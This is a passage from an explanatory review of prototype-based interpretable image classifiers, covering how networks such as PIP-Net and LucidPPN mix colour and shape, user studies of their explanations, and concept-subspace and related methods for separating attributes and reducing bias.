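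The way PIP-Net works helps explain its larger fall. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues trained the network to assign each region of a photograph to a single prototype where possible. Before it learns any classes, the network learns to give the same prototype to matching regions in two altered copies of a photograph, so the choice of alterations influences which differences the prototypes ignore. It then scores each class by adding up the weights of the prototypes found in the image, and colour can affect any of those prototypes.

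PIP-Net displays each prototype as ten patches. On the bird test images, an average of 93% of a prototype's ten best patches contained the same body part. This measure, called purity, does not show whether a prototype responds to the body part or to its colour, because ten patches of blue heads would score perfectly either way. Nauta and colleagues note that some prototypes may encode a colour rather than a body part, such as "anything bright blue".

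Recoloured photographs of cars give the clearest evidence that a network can use a feature it hardly needs. Pach and colleagues changed photographs of the Lamborghini Aventador, which is typically red in the data, to green and yellow. In 24 cases the single-branch network mistook the car for the typically green Gallardo or the typically yellow Diablo, while LucidPPN named it correctly. The reverse happened in 3 cases. The three cars have noticeably different headlights and bumpers, so the images still contained clues to the right answer. In a similar test with red cardinals recoloured yellow and indigo, the corresponding counts were 34 and 1.

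These classes are probably not typical, because each has a characteristic colour that the network could learn as a shortcut. Li and colleagues' data offered less opportunity for such shortcuts, since their paints are spread almost evenly over the viewing angles. But the single-branch network's accuracy on cars was only 0.2 points above the grey branch's, and nobody would have predicted the errors on the Aventador from that comparison.

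### What people learn from the explanations

In the 2024 version of the paper, Pach and colleagues tested whether people could use the explanations to predict which bird species a network had chosen. Sixty online workers took part, 30 for each network. They saw the prototypes for the network's two most probable species, without numerical scores, and guessed which one it had chosen. They were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net (p = 0.044), compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

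Pach and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit to readers came from the training on parts, which lets them compare heads with heads and wings with wings, rather than from separating colour. The evidence is a control group added in the version published in 2025. Thirty more workers saw explanations from the single-branch network, which had no grey patches or colour bars. They were right 69.9% of the time, which is not significantly different from LucidPPN's result.

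Forty workers rated how much colour had influenced LucidPPN's predictions. Colour counted as important if the full network was right and the grey branch alone was wrong, and as unimportant if both were right. Workers who saw only the patches and colour bars were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Those who also saw the grey and colour scores were right 60.9% of the time (p = 0.016 for the difference). So people may be unable to tell from the pictures whether colour mattered, even when an explanation displays colour separately.

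### Several patches for each prototype

Ma and colleagues leave colour and shape together in the code. They try to reduce the ambiguity by showing several training patches from the ball around each prototype. One loss term draws patches towards several prototypes of their class, so that the balls contain enough examples, and another keeps the balls small.

Ma and colleagues' example of a male ruby-throated hummingbird shows how seeing several patches can correct a reader's first impression of a prototype. A single ProtoPNet patch shows the red throat, which suggests that the prototype stands for a red throat. The patches from Ma and colleagues' version share a grey head and the transition to the body, with red or grey on the throat and white on the breast, which suggests something broader.

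All patches in a ball get the same score, so differences between them are more informative than similarities. If every patch has a red throat, the prototype may require red, or the training photographs may contain no otherwise similar bird with a throat of another colour. The equivalent for Li and colleagues' cars would be to show the real cars whose codes lie closest to each prototype. Red, white and blue cars at nearly the same distance would support their conclusion much better than one decoded car in an average colour.

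In one bird network with 202 prototypes, giving the balls a small starting radius left only 61 prototypes with any patches, and removing the others reduced accuracy from 85.4% to 81.5%. With a slightly larger radius, 188 prototypes had patches and accuracy stayed at 85.2%. Ma and colleagues warn that if the balls are too large, their patches may have too little in common.

The change had little effect on accuracy across several kinds of network. In a user study much like that of Pach and colleagues, people identified the network's choice 62.1% of the time when shown several patches and 51.5% of the time when shown ProtoPNet's single patches (p = 0.003). Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not state what the patches share, so readers still have to work it out. Sometimes the patches have no single concept in common. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) describes a method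 for splitting such mixed PIP-Net prototypes into separate concepts.

### Separate prototypes for separate attributes

A third approach separates attributes inside the code. Ideally, repainting a car would change its code only in directions perpendicular to the differences between the angle prototypes. Tucker and Shah's concept subspace network, from *Prototype Based Classification from Hierarchy to Fairness* (2022), encourages a similar arrangement. It keeps Li and colleagues' encoder, decoder and prototypes but drops the weight matrix *W*. It has a separate set of prototypes for each attribute, so a version for cars could have one set for angles and another for paints.

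The prototypes in a set define a flat surface, called a concept subspace, which is a line for two prototypes and usually a plane for three. If *z*<sub>proj</sub> is the point on this surface nearest to the code *z*, then

‖*z* − *p*<sub>j</sub>‖² = ‖*z*<sub>proj</sub> − *p*<sub>j</sub>‖² + ‖*z* − *z*<sub>proj</sub>‖².

The last term is the same for every prototype in the set, so it cancels in the softmax. Only movement along the angle surface can change the predicted angle.

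Tucker and Shah use two penalties to make attributes independent. The first is the average squared cosine of the angles between the directions that span the two subspaces. For two lines, it is 1 if they are parallel, 0.5 at 45° and 0 at right angles. This penalty constrains only the prototypes, so the encoder could still place most red cars near the prototype for 30°. The second penalty therefore pushes the part of the code outside each subspace towards the same normal distribution around every prototype.

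They tested independence on tables of personal data rather than images. In one dataset, the network predicted credit risk and was meant to keep this separate from whether a person was over 25. One measure of independence was a linear probe for age, which scored 81%, the same as the baseline for random guessing. Another was disparate impact, which compares how often the two age groups receive the favourable prediction, with 1 meaning equally often. For a third measure, ρ, they moved each code in the direction that changed the predicted age, then divided the resulting change in the credit prediction by the change in the age prediction.

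| Penalties | Credit accuracy | ρ | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 73% | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Right angles only | 73% | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Distribution only | 72% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Neither | 75% | 0.13 | 0.64 |

Like the grey branch's unchanged accuracy, a ρ of zero follows from the design. The direction that changes the predicted age lies in the age subspace, which is at right angles to the credit subspace, so moving along it cannot affect the credit prediction. But the two age groups still received favourable predictions at quite different rates, and the penalties improved disparate impact only from 0.64 to 0.70. ρ measures the effect of moving the code, whereas a difference between real people can also affect where the encoder places them in the credit subspace. Similarly, a ρ of zero between paint and angle would not guarantee that repainting a car leaves its predicted angle unchanged,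 so this would still have to be tested with repainted images.

Separating attributes can also reduce accuracy when they interact. In another experiment, Tucker and Shah predicted which of eight holes a person was reaching for from the movement of the hand. An unconstrained network was right 81% of the time, but it could also identify which of the eight volunteers was reaching, with over 60% accuracy. Keeping the volunteer's identity at right angles to the target reduced accuracy on the holes to 41%. Adding a third set of prototypes for left and right raised it to 55%.

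### Later ways of dividing the code

Two methods from 2026 have the same aim but use stronger statistical tools. *FairSplit* (2026) reserves one part of the code for the sensitive attribute and classifies from the rest. Its penalty, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, can detect non-linear dependence that a linear probe would miss. For linear classifiers, the paper proves a guarantee on demographic parity, the condition that each prediction is equally common in every group. Perfect parity would mean, for example, that the network predicts an angle of 30° equally often for red and blue cars. Repainting a car could still change its predicted angle, as long as such changes balanced out.

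*KINDER* (2026) removes the attribute instead of storing it separately. It averages the features of each group and projects the differences between these averages out of the code. Averages of the raw code would miss some information, such as the colour of cars whose codes lie on two circles with the same centre. *KINDER* therefore first transforms the code into a larger set of non-linear features, in which such groups can have different averages.

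Making prototypes perpendicular does not by itself separate colour from shape. *OPAL* (2026) gives each class its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, which keeps the classes apart but leaves colour and shape mixed within each one.

Straight perpendicular directions may be the wrong geometry for some pairs of attributes. *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* (2026) describes prototypes that a network learned from images in which only an object's hue and size varied. A flat grid failed to separate hue from size because hues form a circle, and a cylinder did not separate them well either. A cone worked, with hue running around it and size along its axis, because the effect of hue grows with the size of the object. The effect of a car's paint may likewise vary with the viewing angle, so a single set of colour directions might fit some angles better than others.
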